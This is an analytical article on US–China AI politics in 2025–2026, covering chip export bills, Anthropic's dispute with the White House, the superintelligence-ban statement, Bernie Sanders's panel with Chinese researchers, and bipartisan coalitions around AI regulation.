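On 3 December Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, gave the last approval needed to include the bills in the final defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The bills are not yet law. Brendan Steinhauser runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that courts conservatives. He gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

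Even if all three pass, opponents of the H200 sales will have won less than the committee votes suggest. Banks's office presents the Overwatch Act as writing Trump's existing restrictions into law (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Trump already bars Blackwell sales, so the act would mainly stop him from lifting that ban for 18 months. Washington could still license H200s case by case, though Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling them to China under licence. Suspicion of Huang also did more to revive the bills than arguments about AI safety did.

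Some people who worried about AI doubted that the sales were worth fighting. On the EA Forum, alesziegler wrote that the arguments against the sales made no sense to them, even though people whose judgment they respected thought the sales were very bad for humanity.

### Anthropic against the White House

Anthropic and the Trump administration both want to beat China but disagree about what that means. Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and on that view every chip sold to China counts as progress. Transformer reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Dario Amodei expects AI more capable than any Nobel laureate within a few years. If he is right, chips sold now could help China when the lead matters most.

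The dispute is as much about when AGI will arrive as about China. It is also about money, since Nvidia profits from selling chips to Chinese customers, while Anthropic competes with those customers. The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* reports that Amodei has also clashed with Sacks over regulation, and that in December 2025 Trump signed an order to hamper state AI laws.

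Anthropic gained little from this White House by talking about China. The administration approved the H200 sales that Amodei opposed, and in June 2026 it briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. In November it restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, as Amodei had asked, but this came two months after his essay and a week after Huang resigned, so the Nvidia scandal may have mattered more. Anthropic's position has had much more support in Congress, including from Democrats, who will control it from January. MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls* reports that Democrats are pressing for more oversight of chip exports.

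### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025, Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who worked for Presidents Obama and Biden, both signed it. Other signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, and Mary Robinson, a former Irish president who belongs to The Elders, a group of retired leaders who work for peace.

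Tegmark jokingly calls this alliance the "Bernie to Bannon coalition", after Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Bannon's part in it reflects a quarrel among Trump's supporters. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes nationalist populists such as Bannon and Tucker Carlson on one side, and technology investors such as Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel on the other.

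The statement does not mention China, which made it easier to sign for people who agreed that nobody should build superintelligence but disagreed about how to stop Beijing from building it. When Sanders took up the question of how to stop Beijing six months later, few politicians joined him.

### The Sanders panel

On 29 April 2026 Sanders held a 75-minute discussion at the Capitol about AI as an existential threat. Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, took part, and two Chinese scholars joined online: Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi, head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, 2026).

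Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* records the remarks of the two researchers, Zeng and Xue. Zeng, who recalled joining Xue and Tegmark in the superintelligence statement, said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Citing Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, he added that AI with mathematically proven safety might be impossible. This overstates Gödel's and Turing's results, which show that no general method can settle every such question. Researchers might still prove that one particular system is safe. Xue proposed that the two countries find "safe zones" for joint work despite their rivalry, such as safety standards and technical protocols.

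Critics attacked the event before it began. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Stoll wrote in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* that Sanders was working with people closely linked to the Communist Party. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security, according to Particle News' summary *House Intel chair calls Sanders a national security threat over AI panel*. There has been no public finding of an intelligence breach, according to the same summary. The Washington Post's editorial board called Sanders's ideas a dangerous "cooperation fantasy".

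The critics are right that the guests were not independent of the Chinese state. Xue advises China's cabinet, and when Sanders asked how China regulates AI, Xue gave a mostly flattering answer, admitting only to "weaknesses and problems here and there". But a ban on superintelligence would stop Chinese companies as well as American ones, so supporting one is unlikely to help China win. Sanders replied that if Trump could meet with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could meet too (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)).

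Two weeks later Bessent was in Beijing discussing AI guardrails with Chinese officials. He told CNBC that China was interested in talking because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is consistent with his attack on Sanders, since an official can negotiate with a rival and still object to foreigners advising Congress. But it shows that much of the outrage was about who was talking to China. Sanders wanted more from the talks than Bessent did. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he asked Trump and Xi to let scientists develop red lines and to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

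### The cost of talking about security

Samm Sacks, a US–China technology scholar, told Transformer it was "an open secret" in Washington that almost any measure can succeed if its backers link it to China. The GAIN AI Act is a counterexample, but near-unanimous votes for the other chip bills suggest she is mostly right.

Opponents of safety laws can also invoke competition with China. In November 2025 Trump wanted Congress to use the defence bill to override state AI laws, and warned that otherwise "China will easily catch us in the AI race" (Aggregoctt's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). A month earlier Carson had supported the GAIN AI Act as a way to "keep the U.S. ahead on AI development". Both men treated American leadership as the goal, though Carson opposed the override. Congress left both measures out of the bill, so Carson's language did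 not lose him the fight over the override. The Overwatch Act is a more direct problem for people who fear a race, because it requires the government to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy".

The effect on work with Chinese counterparts is harder to establish. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads international governance work at Concordia AI in Beijing, told Transformer that race talk "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Xue told Sanders's audience that geopolitics makes it very hard for the leading AI countries to design guardrails together. Beijing condemned the American chip bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

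Kevin Werbach, a law scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, helped organise a workshop on AI governance at Peking University in May 2025, a month after Washington stopped H20 sales, and found "great interest on both sides" in new ideas. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025), he sees room for joint work on testing AI systems and on the risks of open models. He expects less progress on AI for hacking, since neither country is likely to give up a capability its intelligence agencies want.

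Werbach's workshop doesn't contradict Ng, because academics can keep meeting while officials quarrel. Silicon Ranch thinks export controls hamper engagement only slightly. It advises people who design the controls to live in China if they can and to listen more than they talk. Its argument that different organisations should handle controls and engagement also applies to lobbying, since Chinese researchers can read the press releases of a group that campaigns for chip bans in Washington.

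### The cost of talking about cooperation

Advocates of cooperation still have Chinese contacts but few political allies in power. Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician calling for serious international cooperation on the dangers of AI, and his audience as largely congressional staff and progressive activists. Many Republicans also worry about AI, and Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have introduced bills to restrict its use. Supporting domestic rules doesn't open them to accusations of helping Beijing, but inviting Chinese experts to the Capitol would.

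Steinhauser responds to this problem by combining the two messages. He told Axios that the United States should talk to China about AI "from a position of strength", and called the Communist Party an adversary. This makes talks acceptable to conservatives, but it commits him to supporting an American lead that a treaty might limit.

### Where the two camps still work together

Both camps want the right to regulate AI at home. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a tax bill. In Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, Carson called freezing state laws without a serious replacement "a political nonstarter". Opponents of the ban also wanted to protect children and artists, so the vote does not measure how many senators feared superintelligence.

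Groups with different aims support the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government suspend or shut down AI products. ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI both speak of keeping America ahead, while the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI want to ban superintelligence. Note's *The Manufactured 'Bipartisan'* summarises an article hostile to the coalition, which argues that it is narrower than it looks because much of its money comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. A shared donor may explain why the groups cooperate, but they still disagree about how far to restrict AI.

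The Chip Security Act could also serve both camps. Hawks want to know where chips are so that they can catch smugglers, and inspectors enforcing a treaty would need the same information. A tracker that only the US government could read would not satisfy the Chinese government, but companies would have learned how to build trackers.

The act's sponsors would probably not all support a treaty. One of them, the Democrat Ted Lieu, also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Another, Rick Crawford, called Sanders a threat to national security for inviting two Chinese scholars to speak.
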